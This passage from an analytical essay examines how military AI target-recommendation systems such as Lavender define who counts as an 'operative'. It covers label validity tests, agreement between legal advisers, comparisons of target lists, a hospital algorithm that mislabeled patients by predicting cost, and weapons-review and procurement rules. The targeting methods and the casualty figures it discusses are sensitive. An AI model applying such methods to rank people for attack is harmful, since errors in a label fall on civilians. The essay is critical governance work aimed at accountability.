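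*Ground(less) Truth* recommends the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child-welfare software. Developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A perfect model of strike records would predict which people soldiers call fighters after killing them. *Ground(less) Truth* also suggests comparing a model's predictions with several other outcomes that experts consider related to the one they care about. For membership in an armed group, these could include captured personnel files, interrogations and the group's death notices.

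The problem is in one respect easier in targeting than in the courts. Whether a man had a combat function before a strike is a fact that someone may have recorded, while nobody can establish what a jailed defendant would have done on bail.

### A database of named fighters

The Israeli military appears to hold a list of this kind. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 +972 Magazine investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, described a classified database in which military intelligence names 47,653 people it considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own internal documents, which the reporters could not verify.

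By May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. Each entry for a death the army considers certain includes a specific piece of intelligence. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then. If all the dead outside the 8,900 were civilians, civilians made up 83% of the total.

Israeli officials had given much higher figures for fighters killed. One estimate of about 17,000, from late 2024, came from the army's Southern Command and was not backed by a list of names. A security source said that early in the war the army had relied on commanders who reported killing "five terrorists". An intelligence source who accompanied the troops said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". According to this source, the brigade's reports implied that Israel had killed 200% of the Hamas operatives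 in the area, which is impossible, so the reports fail the test of face validity. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former army ombudsman, said that the army measured success by the number killed, so people lied about it. If so, the count had the same weakness as the Phoenix Program's quotas. It would be poor training data for the same reason as records made under the reported American rule that counted men in a strike zone as combatants.

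The 83% is also uncertain. The calculation counts everyone without an entry in the database as a civilian, just as the field reports counted many of the dead as fighters. But the database leaves out operatives whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group, so the true number of fighters killed is probably higher. The ministry's total probably also leaves out many of the dead, which could push the civilian share back up.

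In its first response to +972 Magazine and Local Call, the army did not dispute the numbers and described the count as a complex intelligence process. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, it said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems. It gave no further explanation, though it had confirmed that the database exists.

Later figures have not resolved the matter. Shortly before the ceasefire of October 2025, the army claimed to have killed at least 22,000 fighters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war*. That is about 13,000 more than the database recorded in May, while the ministry's total rose by fewer than 19,000 between May and late January 2026. If both counts of fighters were complete, about 70% of the newly recorded dead would have been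 fighters, compared with 17% before. More likely, the two counts include different people. Israeli media reported in January 2026 that the military had accepted a total of around 70,000 dead, according to Reuters (2026). Officials were still working out how many of them were civilians, according to a report by Israel's public broadcaster cited in ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza*.

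None of these totals measures Lavender's accuracy. If every strike killed one correctly identified fighter and five of his relatives, 83% of the dead would be civilians even though every target was correct. To test the labels, the army would have to compare the names Lavender recommended with those in the database. The share of recommended people who have an entry would estimate precision, and the share of entries that Lavender recommended would estimate what proportion of operatives it found.

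Such a comparison would be the best available test of convergent validity, provided that the two lists are independent. Captured personnel files are a different kind of evidence from phone contacts, but if analysts added names to the database because Lavender had flagged them, those matches would not independently confirm Lavender's labels. The army would also have to allow for people who joined after Lavender's list was drawn up, since Hamas recruited an estimated 15,000 operatives during the war, according to American intelligence. A personnel file establishes that someone belonged to the military wing, which is enough under the Israeli government's test, but the Red Cross test would also require examining what each person did there.

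### Whether war leaves time for testing

These tests require checking only a sample of the names. An officer who defended the reliance on Lavender told +972 Magazine that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", but that objection doesn't apply to a sample, and the army reportedly checked one of several hundred. At 20 minutes a file, ten analysts could check 500 people in about two working days. Checking whether each person fought, as well as whether he was affiliated, would take only moderately longer.

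Much of the testing could also happen before a war. "Colonel Yoav" said Unit 8200 first used its system in May 2021, more than two years before Hamas's attack, and +972 Magazine's sources said Lavender had served as an auxiliary tool before the army approved its lists wholesale. In that time, developers could have compared the definition with the law and scored known civil defence workers, since neither task needs battlefield data.

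The objection is stronger when the category is new. When the Israeli army decided to target junior operatives, developers may have had few confirmed ones to test against. Results from peacetime tests may also not hold in a war, because people's movements and phone use change. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. Delay is also dangerous, because a fighter whom the army fails to find may go on to kill people.

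These are good reasons to accept incomplete tests, but not to treat an untested rating as if it had passed. Officers did that if they accepted names after checking only that the person was a man. Wallach and colleagues want stronger evidence where the stakes are higher. A military that lacks such evidence for a rating can still use the rating to decide which files its analysts open first, and require them to establish what each person does before anyone approves an attack.

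## Measuring how far a target list depends on the definition

Two lawyers can agree on every fact in the water-office clerk's file and still disagree about whether an army may attack the clerk. To find out how much such disagreements matter, a military can give the same cases to several independent experts, or it can produce the target list under each defensible definition and compare the lists.

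### Two advisers and 200 profiles

Suppose two legal advisers, working separately, read the same 200 profiles from a target list and mark the people the army may lawfully attack. Adviser A marks 60 people and adviser B marks 40, including 35 whom A also marked.

| | B marks | B does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| A does not mark | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

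They agree on 170 profiles, or 85%. But they would often agree by luck, since both leave most people unmarked. If A marked 30% of profiles at random and B marked 20%, they would both mark 6% (0.3 × 0.2) and both pass over 56% (0.7 × 0.8), for an expected agreement of 62%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the remaining 38 points that the advisers achieved:

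κ = (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With 200 profiles, the margin of error is about 0.13.

A kappa of 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement under a common rule of thumb, but that term is too generous for a target list. The advisers marked 65 people between them, and both marked only 35 of those. If the profiles were a random sample from a list of 10,000, A would approve about 3,000 names and B about 2,000.

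Kappa also depends on how many people the advisers mark. If each had marked only 20 profiles and they still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be 0.17. Anyone who reports a kappa should therefore include the table it was calculated from.

### Carelessness or a different definition

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement between annotators into three groups: faults in the task, such as unclear instructions or sloppy work; ambiguity in the material; and differences in the annotators' perspectives. Better instructions can fix sloppy work, but two lawyers who interpret the law differently will still disagree unless the instructions specify which interpretation to use.

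Where the disagreements cluster is a good clue. Suppose 40 of the 200 profiles describe employees of the armed group's administration, and A marks 22 of them while B marks none.

| Profiles | Number | A marks | B marks | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 40 | 22 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| Everyone else | 160 | 38 | 40 | 95% | 0.86 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 85% | 0.61 |

(Kappa is always 0 when one adviser gives every case the same answer, so the 45% is more informative in the first row.)

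Carelessness probably doesn't explain the 30 disagreements, because careless mistakes would involve all kinds of profiles and go in both directions. Of the 30, 22 concern one kind of job, and A marks the person in 25. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 tries.

That still doesn't prove that the advisers use different definitions, because A may simply accept weaker evidence that an employee also fights. To separate the two explanations, each adviser can answer two questions about every profile: what does this person probably do, and may an army attack someone who does that? If they agree on the first and differ on the second, they disagree about the definition.

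Discussion can also help show whether two advisers, A and B, disagree about the facts or the definition. If A missed a line in the file, A will probably change the answer once B points to it. If A replies that the clerk takes the group's pay and orders, and B replies that the clerk does not fight, rereading the file will not settle the disagreement. The advisers should write down their answers before they talk and give a reason for every later change, because a junior lawyer may give way to a senior one without being persuaded.

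Research on language supports the idea that some disagreements last. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone could not explain it. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) adds that the disagreement also persisted when people were given more context.

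### Keeping the disagreement in the data

People who build datasets usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cites evidence that "disagreement removal" is widespread and notes that annotators also disagree about objects in photographs and satellite images.

A majority vote can make a target list depend on who sits on the panel. If three of five advisers read the law broadly and two read it narrowly, every clerk is labeled an "operative" in the training data. If a narrow reader replaces one of the three, no clerk is. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) used a check that would expose this. It removed one vote at a time from the five on each of 225 items and found that its results about disagreement remained stable. In the clerk example, removing one broad reader's vote would leave a tie.

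The simplest alternative is a soft label, which records the share of votes, so the clerk gets 0.6 instead of 1. Another is to enter each adviser's answer as a separate training example. *Instance-Level Costs* cites a large study in which these two methods outperformed more complicated ones. With the squared penalty, a model trained either way learns to give clerks a score of 0.6.

Some researchers also test models against the spread of votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition of the Learning with Disagreements competition, which has used measures such as the Manhattan distance. This is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual vote shares. If a model predicts a 90–10 split on the clerk and the advisers split 60–40, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A test against the majority label would count this prediction as correct.

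Soft labels mix disagreement about law with uncertainty about facts, which is a serious drawback in targeting. The clerk's score of 0.6 means that everyone knows what he does and three lawyers in five would permit an attack. Another man's 0.6 might mean that there is a 60% chance he belongs to a rocket crew. An officer using a threshold of 0.5 would see both men recommended, with nothing to distinguish the two cases. A separate score for each definition would keep the legal disagreement separate from the factual uncertainty.

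*Instance-Level Costs* proposes a measure that gives less weight to a model's mistakes on cases where annotators disagreed. That may be sensible when nobody can say which answer is right, but on a target list it would discount mistakes about clerks and police officers, the people whose status depends on the definition.

Simulating all five lawyers with a language model would cost less, but *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites studies in which language models often failed to reproduce patterns of human disagreement, particularly on tasks that required understanding context. Newer models may do better, but a military would have to check them against real lawyers first.

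### Comparing the lists

A panel shows where experts disagree, but not how many names on a list of thousands depend on the disagreement. To measure this, developers can relabel the training examples under each definition, retrain the model on the same residents and features, and produce a new list each time. If the model already scores roles such as fighting and office work separately, they can rescore everyone without the disputed role instead of retraining.

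Suppose the payroll definition and a fighters-only definition each produce a list of 10,000 people in the invented territory, and 6,500 names are on both. Each list has 3,500 names of its own, so 13,500 people are on at least one. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is 6,500 / 13,500, or 48%. It is also correct to say that the lists share 65% of their names, but that suggests closer agreement, so a report should give the counts.

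The overlap does not reveal who the other 7,000 people are. They might be:

| | Payroll list | Leave | Enter | Fighters-only list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 6,000 | 300 | 1,800 | 7,500 |
| Employees | 3,000 | 2,600 | 100 | 500 |
| Others | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |

The narrower definition removes most of the employees from the list and raises the number of fighters, but it also doubles the number of people with no tie to the group. The list has to stay at 10,000 names, so the model replaces the employees with the next-highest-scoring people, many of whom have no tie to the group. A military should therefore also compare the lists at a fixed standard of evidence and let the list from the narrower definition shrink.

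In reality the military would not know who the fighters are, but it could still break down the people added to and removed from the list by what its records contain, such as employer, occupation, age, sex and district. If a commander learned that 2,600 of the 3,500 people removed were employees of the administration, he or she would know to ask whether working for the administration makes someone a lawful target.

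Some names on a target list would change even if the definition stayed the same, because two equally accurate models seldom produce the same ranking. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of changing the model and changing the label, using data from a health-care program with limited places. Selection could change for roughly 1% to 2% of cases, depending on the label, when they kept the label fixed and allowed slightly less accurate models, and for nearly 5% when they varied the weights given to three reasonable labels. They held the number of places constant because two models can otherwise appear to disagree only because one selects more people.

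Percentages like these depend heavily on the denominator. The two lists in the invented territory differ on 0.7% of all adults, but on 52% of the people who appear on at least one list.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also count "stable points", cases that get the same decision from every acceptable model. When they selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those patients stayed selected under every weighting. They regard this stability as strong justification for a decision, but it is weaker justification in targeting, because both models use the same phone records and can make the same mistake. The 6,500 names on both lists could include a man who bought a fighter's old phone.

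### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known civilian comparison of labels concerns the American software that picks patients for extra care, which Jacobs and Wallach use as an example. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the software's inputs, its scores and the label it was built to predict, which outsiders rarely get.

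The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. A large academic hospital automatically considered patients with the top 3% of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score and had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to obstacles such as poverty, distrust and discrimination. They estimate that closing the health gap between patients with equal scores would raise the Black share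 of the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. One label, "avoidable cost", was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
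| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive and sick patients, so someone could have defended choosing any of them on overall performance. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

Doctors' decisions corrected little of this. The patients who joined the program were 19.2% Black. Enrolling people at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors could see extra information about each patient, but the score had largely determined whom they considered.

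After the researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They kept the same patients, features and training process.

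The hospital's records contained diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills, an advantage that a military would lack. A military can still compare the lists two definitions produce, but it will find it harder to show which list is closer to the truth.

### Later work on the hospital data

Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version of their data to protect patients' privacy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used it to test whether more information helps a model that has the wrong label. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other with only the 128 that described current health. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

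Arrests illustrate the explanation given by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes to acquire the record, and so is less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will use the neighborhood to raise the score of the person who is less likely to offend. They prove more generally that dropping a feature improves a simple linear model's predictions of the true outcome if, among people otherwise alike, the feature goes up with the label and down with the true outcome, or the reverse.

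An army might watch one district more closely than others. A harmless man there can accumulate intelligence reports more easily, so a man with three reports may be less likely to be a fighter if he lives in that district than if he lives elsewhere. If analysts tend to label people from that district as fighters, adding the district to the model would improve its test results but make its list worse at finding fighters. The developers could check this on a few hundred people whose roles investigators had established individually. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group when collecting it for everyone is too expensive.

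Other researchers have looked for ways to spot a bad label in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared the same three labels using a measure of how differently a model learns from two groups' data. Among high-risk patients, the gap between Black and white patients was 0.47 with total cost as the label and statistically indistinguishable from zero with chronic conditions. But among lower-risk patients, the gap remained significant under every label.

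Watson-Daniels and colleagues also combined the labels. They found that a score with 95% of its weight on chronic conditions and 5% on total cost gave the highest share of Black patients. A hospital can reasonably care about both health and cost, but an army can't average the Red Cross and American tests this way, because no government defines a lawful target by a weighted average of the two.

### What the comparison cannot settle

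The result depends on which definitions the developers compare. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) shows this effect in biology, where researchers predict what kind of cell an immature cell will become. The prediction changed for 3.8% of cells across 24 versions of one algorithm, and for 17.3% across 24 versions drawn from two algorithms. Two analysts who each compared only eight versions could report figures that differed thirtyfold, depending on which versions they chose.

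A military that compared three wordings of its payroll rule would find nearly identical lists, and could truthfully report that the definition hardly mattered. The definitions compared should include at least the narrowest and widest readings that the military's own lawyers consider defensible, and the lawyers should choose them before anyone sees the lists. Some readings won't fit this procedure. Under the Israeli Supreme Court's case-by-case approach, for example, developers could only set the gray cases aside for individual examination.

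A high overlap, even in a fair comparison, would not make a definition lawful. If both definitions include police officers, the officers will be on both lists, whether or not the law allows attacks on them. A low overlap doesn't show which definition is wrong, either. Jacobs and Wallach warn that arguing about values in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people a system affects to take part. An overlap of 48% could have that effect if military officers treated it as a technical defect for engineers to fix.

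All the comparisons of labels described here are civilian. The published accounts of Lavender describe no similar comparison, although B.'s remark that the number of names depended on "the bar" suggests that some officers had seen the number change. An armed force may have compared lists in secret. A force that wanted to start would need training data that record what each person does. If the data label each person only as an "operative", nobody can remove the clerks without reopening every case.

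## How a definition could be reviewed and contested before deployment

Comparing target lists helps only if someone has the authority to reject a definition because of the result. Governments already review new weapons, software purchases and individual attacks. In most of these reviews, someone could ask how the military defines "operative", but almost no rules require them to.

### Legal review of new weapons

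Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party, reviews new weapons under its own policy. Governments carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that recommends targets. The narrow view excludes it because the software injures nobody and, like a map, only informs people who then choose a weapon. The wide view includes it as a means or method of warfare because it helps decide whom an army attacks, which is part of how the army fights. The wide view fits target recommendation systems better, since a change to the software can change who is killed even if the weapons stay the same. But it needs a limit, because otherwise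 lawyers would have to review even routine spreadsheets at headquarters.

Even a military that accepts the wide view might never examine the label definition. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Lavender and The Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, because the problem is less their design than how the army uses them. Software that ranks people can be used lawfully if the definition is sound and analysts check each name. A reviewer could therefore approve the software before anyone had chosen the training examples, and the army could then take those examples from a payroll.

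Assaad and Dorsey also think that a review can go out of date. Maven began as a tool for analyzing video, and its operators later used it for targeting, a change that Assaad and Dorsey think calls for a new review. They do not discuss label definitions, but their argument also applies when a definition changes. If an army widens "operative" to include clerks, different people will be on the list even though the program and the screen look the same.

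### The duty to take precautions

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is a firmer basis for examining labels, because it binds whoever plans an attack, whatever tools they use. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that if planners gave a targeting system outdated information, their failure to set it up properly would itself breach this duty. Bo says that such platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data. It is unclear how much of this Maven could do at the time of the strike, since Palantir reportedly added some checks only afterwards.

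If using stale data can breach the duty, so can training a model on labels taken from a payroll when the military's own lawyers accept only fighters as targets. But the duty concerns attacks, and investigators usually apply it after one has gone wrong, while nobody has to submit a definition for approval beforehand.

Bo adds that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. That gives officials a reason not to put their doubts about a definition in writing. A compulsory record would make it harder for them to stay silent, and it would protect an officer who had raised the problem.

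### National policies and international texts

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are generally exempt. A target recommendation system leaves the selection to an operator, so these officials would seldom review its label definition. Tan (2026) favors updating the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An update would bring labels into the review only if it also covered software that nominates targets.

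Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the armed forces, not just in weapons, and requires teams to assess ethical risks and name the people responsible for them. A reviewer could use its principles on understanding a system and reducing bias to question how a label is defined. But these principles are general and don't require a team to write down which jobs count as membership of an armed group.

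The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing what labels measure, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Developers of civilian systems that the act classes as high-risk must document how they labelled their data and state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", which is nearly a definition of construct validity. A company that sold the same ranking software to a police force and an army might have to explain its labels for police use but not for military use.

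International texts are less specific. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons mostly do not cover recommendation software. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration, since endorsed by more than 50 states, that calls for data sources and documentation that defense personnel can audit. An auditor could request a label definition under that provision, if a written one existed.

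In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément call data a "severely underexplored" issue in discussions of military AI. They include labelling among the practices that need attention, and note that the UN data governance initiatives they reviewed did not deal with military uses.

### Buying the software

A military could also demand a definition when it buys a system. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether American rules would lead a program office to do so. Their test case was a hypothetical program that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They took it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, using 20 principal policy documents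 as of November 2025. They did the same for an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights, to separate the problems of AI from those of buying software in general.

They asked what the documents would require the office to write down or decide about each of five concerns. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it contained a direct instruction, such as a required entry or a named responsible person. They rated it "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was no meaningful guidance.

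| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for recording where data came from, labelling quality or dataset versions |
| Testing | Explicit | The guidance specific to AI appears only in supplementary documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
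| Updates and maintenance | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No fixed point at which officials verify that oversight will work |

The existing rules were generally good enough for the flight planner. Its weather and airspace data already have official owners, and its calculations are fixed, so nobody has to decide what a label means.

An office could therefore follow the guidance on testing, which is its strongest part, and still miss an error in the definition, because the test labels would follow the same payroll rule as the training labels. The gap in the data guidance matters more. Lugo and Davis propose closing it with an annex to each program's data strategy that sets expectations for training and test data. A label definition would fit naturally there, but they mention only labelling quality, which an office could demonstrate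 by showing that its annotators read the payroll accurately.

The ratings are one person's informed judgments, so agreement between raters could not be measured. Lugo and Davis studied what the documents require rather than what offices do, and a good office may ask for more. But they worry that if an office doesn't know what to ask for, the contractor's approach is likely to prevail.

### The loss of staff who might have objected

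In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce harm to civilians, and around 200 people eventually worked on it, according to ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). Before a campaign, they would have mapped civilian life in the area and updated the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Some also served as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

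In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or close the program. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Department of the Army, under a civilian appointee, favored closing the program.

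Hegseth cut the program anyway, and by the start of the Iran war about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time. Central Command's team had shrunk to one person, from 16 according to Defense One or 10 according to an earlier ProPublica account. The command later refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the program's central office went from 40 people to nine during 2025. Defense officials told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate the strike on the school in Minab.

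An evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reports that the Army also ended funding for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was months from its first use. The inspectors found other weaknesses that predated the cuts. Commands lacked common standards for positive identification, which means establishing that a target is what planners believe it to be. The Joint Staff was supposed to standardize the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty, but the inspectors concluded that its work did not meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff asked them to delete that conclusion, and they declined.

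Vague words for certainty can defeat the purpose of a carefully chosen threshold. Suppose one office uses "probable member" for anyone above 60% and another only for those above 80%. A commander who approves attacks on "probable" members has then unknowingly approved two different thresholds.

It is uncertain whether a full staff would have saved the school. Former personnel say that planning for a war with Iran would have triggered a check of the no-strike list months in advance. But the building kept its outdated label while the program was growing, and nobody has publicly established whether the school was on the list. The staff also focused on mistaken identification and harm to bystanders, so deciding whether clerks and police officers belong in the category "operative" would have been a new task.

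In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff. The same commanders supported the idea, according to Defense One.

### A written record for each definition

The following procedure combines the proposals above with practices from data science and official statistics. No armed force is publicly known to use it.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposes that every dataset come with answers to a standard set of questions, including who made it and why, how they labelled it, what it should not be used for and whether anyone will correct labelling errors. A datasheet makes these choices visible to people who had no part in them, but gives those people no power to object.

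Official statisticians can take objections to a category before it comes into force. In January 2023 the US government published proposals to change the categories for race and ethnicity in federal data, asked for comments and received more than 20,000. The final version, in March 2024, added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, many of whom had previously been counted as white. The people described by the categories could comment on them. An army could not realistically invite suspected fighters to do the same, but it can circulate a draft definition, set a date for written objections and answer each one.

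The office that wants the label would draft the record. Lawyers, data scientists and a red team from outside that office would comment, and somebody who is not responsible for the number of targets would run the tests. A commander and a senior lawyer would then approve or reject the definition. For the invented territory, a completed record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | "Operative", version 2, replacing the payroll definition |
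| Definition | A person who currently has a lasting role in preparing, commanding or carrying out the group's attacks |
| Legal basis | The Red Cross test of continuous combat function, which the military has adopted for this campaign |
| Excluded groups | Clerks, police, civil defence workers, recruiters, financiers and former members, unless the person also has a current combat role |
| Boundary cases | Rocket crew member: yes. Water-office clerk: no. Neighbor who once carried a launcher: no. Police officer who trains with a rocket crew: refer to a lawyer |
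| Validity test | Of 500 names drawn from a trial list of 10,000, 375 were fighters (75%, ± 3.8 points) |
| List comparison | 6,500 names also appear on the payroll list. Employees fall from about 3,000 to 500, but people with no tie to the group rise from about 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Permitted use | Choosing which files analysts open first. Nobody may approve an attack on the basis of the score |
| Dissent | One legal adviser would include employees who take orders from the armed wing |
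| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if the group reorganizes |

Boundary cases are more useful to a reviewer than the wording of the definition. Two analysts who agree on the seemingly clear phrase "a lasting role" may still disagree about whether it applies to the police officer who trains with a rocket crew. A reviewer can use such cases without knowing any measurement theory. Jacobs says more generally that people can apply validity tests without knowing their names.

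The test results also limit what the commander can approve. Because a quarter of the people on this list are not fighters, the military may, under the record, use the scores to sort files but not as grounds for an attack. Without the test results, the record would have held only the definition and its legal basis, and it would have looked sound.

### Changes that need fresh approval

Approval would mean little if officers could then widen the definition or lower the threshold on their own. Lugo and Davis warn that offices may treat important changes to a model as ordinary software updates. Any change that could add people to the list, including new training examples, should therefore require fresh approval. The NSA analysts changed their model's working definition of "courier" just by giving it new examples.

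Whoever approves a lower threshold should check what share of the names it adds are fighters, because the average for the whole list can obscure a low share. Suppose officers extend the list of 10,000 by 2,000 people, of whom 800 are fighters. Only 40% of the new names are fighters, but the precision of the whole list falls only from 75% to 69%, because it now contains 8,300 fighters among 12,000 people. Under the threshold formula, recommending people with a 40% chance of being fighters makes sense only to someone who thinks missing a fighter is at least 1.5 times as bad as listing a non-fighter.

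A change that narrows a definition should take effect immediately, with the paperwork afterwards, as when a lawyer finds that the definition wrongly covers firefighters. This rule would deliberately make it easier to take people off a list than to put them on it.

### Who could object

Military lawyers are the obvious people to object to a definition because they can refuse to sign off. But they usually see only its wording, not the training data, so they would also need a sample of labelled cases. They also work for the commanders whose plans they review. Hegseth, who has called military lawyers "roadblocks", dismissed the most senior ones a month after taking office, according to ProPublica.

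Data scientists see the individual training examples, so they can notice problems with a definition. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told a journalist that its training examples troubled him, but none of the published accounts mentions any procedure he could have used to challenge them. If the record for each definition had a place for dissent, the person who signs it would at least see the objection. Its usefulness would depend on whether people could object without losing their jobs.

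Inspectors can demand documents, but they tend to start late and cannot enforce their recommendations. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected a recommendation from the Defense Department's inspector general to produce a plan for complying with the laws on civilian harm, and the disagreement was still unresolved when the evaluation was published. In May 2026, the inspector general announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and processes targets. American attacks on boats in the region had begun the year before.

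Allies have more leverage than most outsiders, because they supply intelligence and bases. Britain, which has joined Additional Protocol I, could refuse to pass names to an American system that applied a wider test of membership than British lawyers accept. Such an objection requires the two governments to talk. According to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026), the United States helped found a group of countries that works on protecting civilians in war, but sent no delegation to the group's September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters.

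Legislators can require the record by law and withhold money from systems that lack one. The law already requires the Pentagon to run its civilian-protection center, so officials could shrink it but not formally close it. Ten Democratic lawmakers protested against the cuts in a letter to Hegseth, ProPublica reports. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Legislators who cite the inspectors to support further action should quote them carefully, because Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* says they found violations of law, whereas their summary says that the department "may not comply" with its policy.

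Outside experts, such as lawyers at the Red Cross or scholars who study the armed group, could review the definition and the boundary cases without seeing any names. They have no military career to risk by objecting. They would be particularly useful for reviewing the list of excluded groups, because someone who knows the territory can identify which offices only provide civilian services such as running water.

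The people classified are in the weakest position to contest a definition, since they normally don't know they have been labelled. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief whom the NSA slides listed as a member of al-Qaeda, did find out. In 2017 he sued the American government with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who believed that drones had tried to kill him in Syria. A federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claims in 2018 because he had not plausibly shown that he was on a kill list. Kareem's case went further, but the judge dismissed it after the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the attacks.

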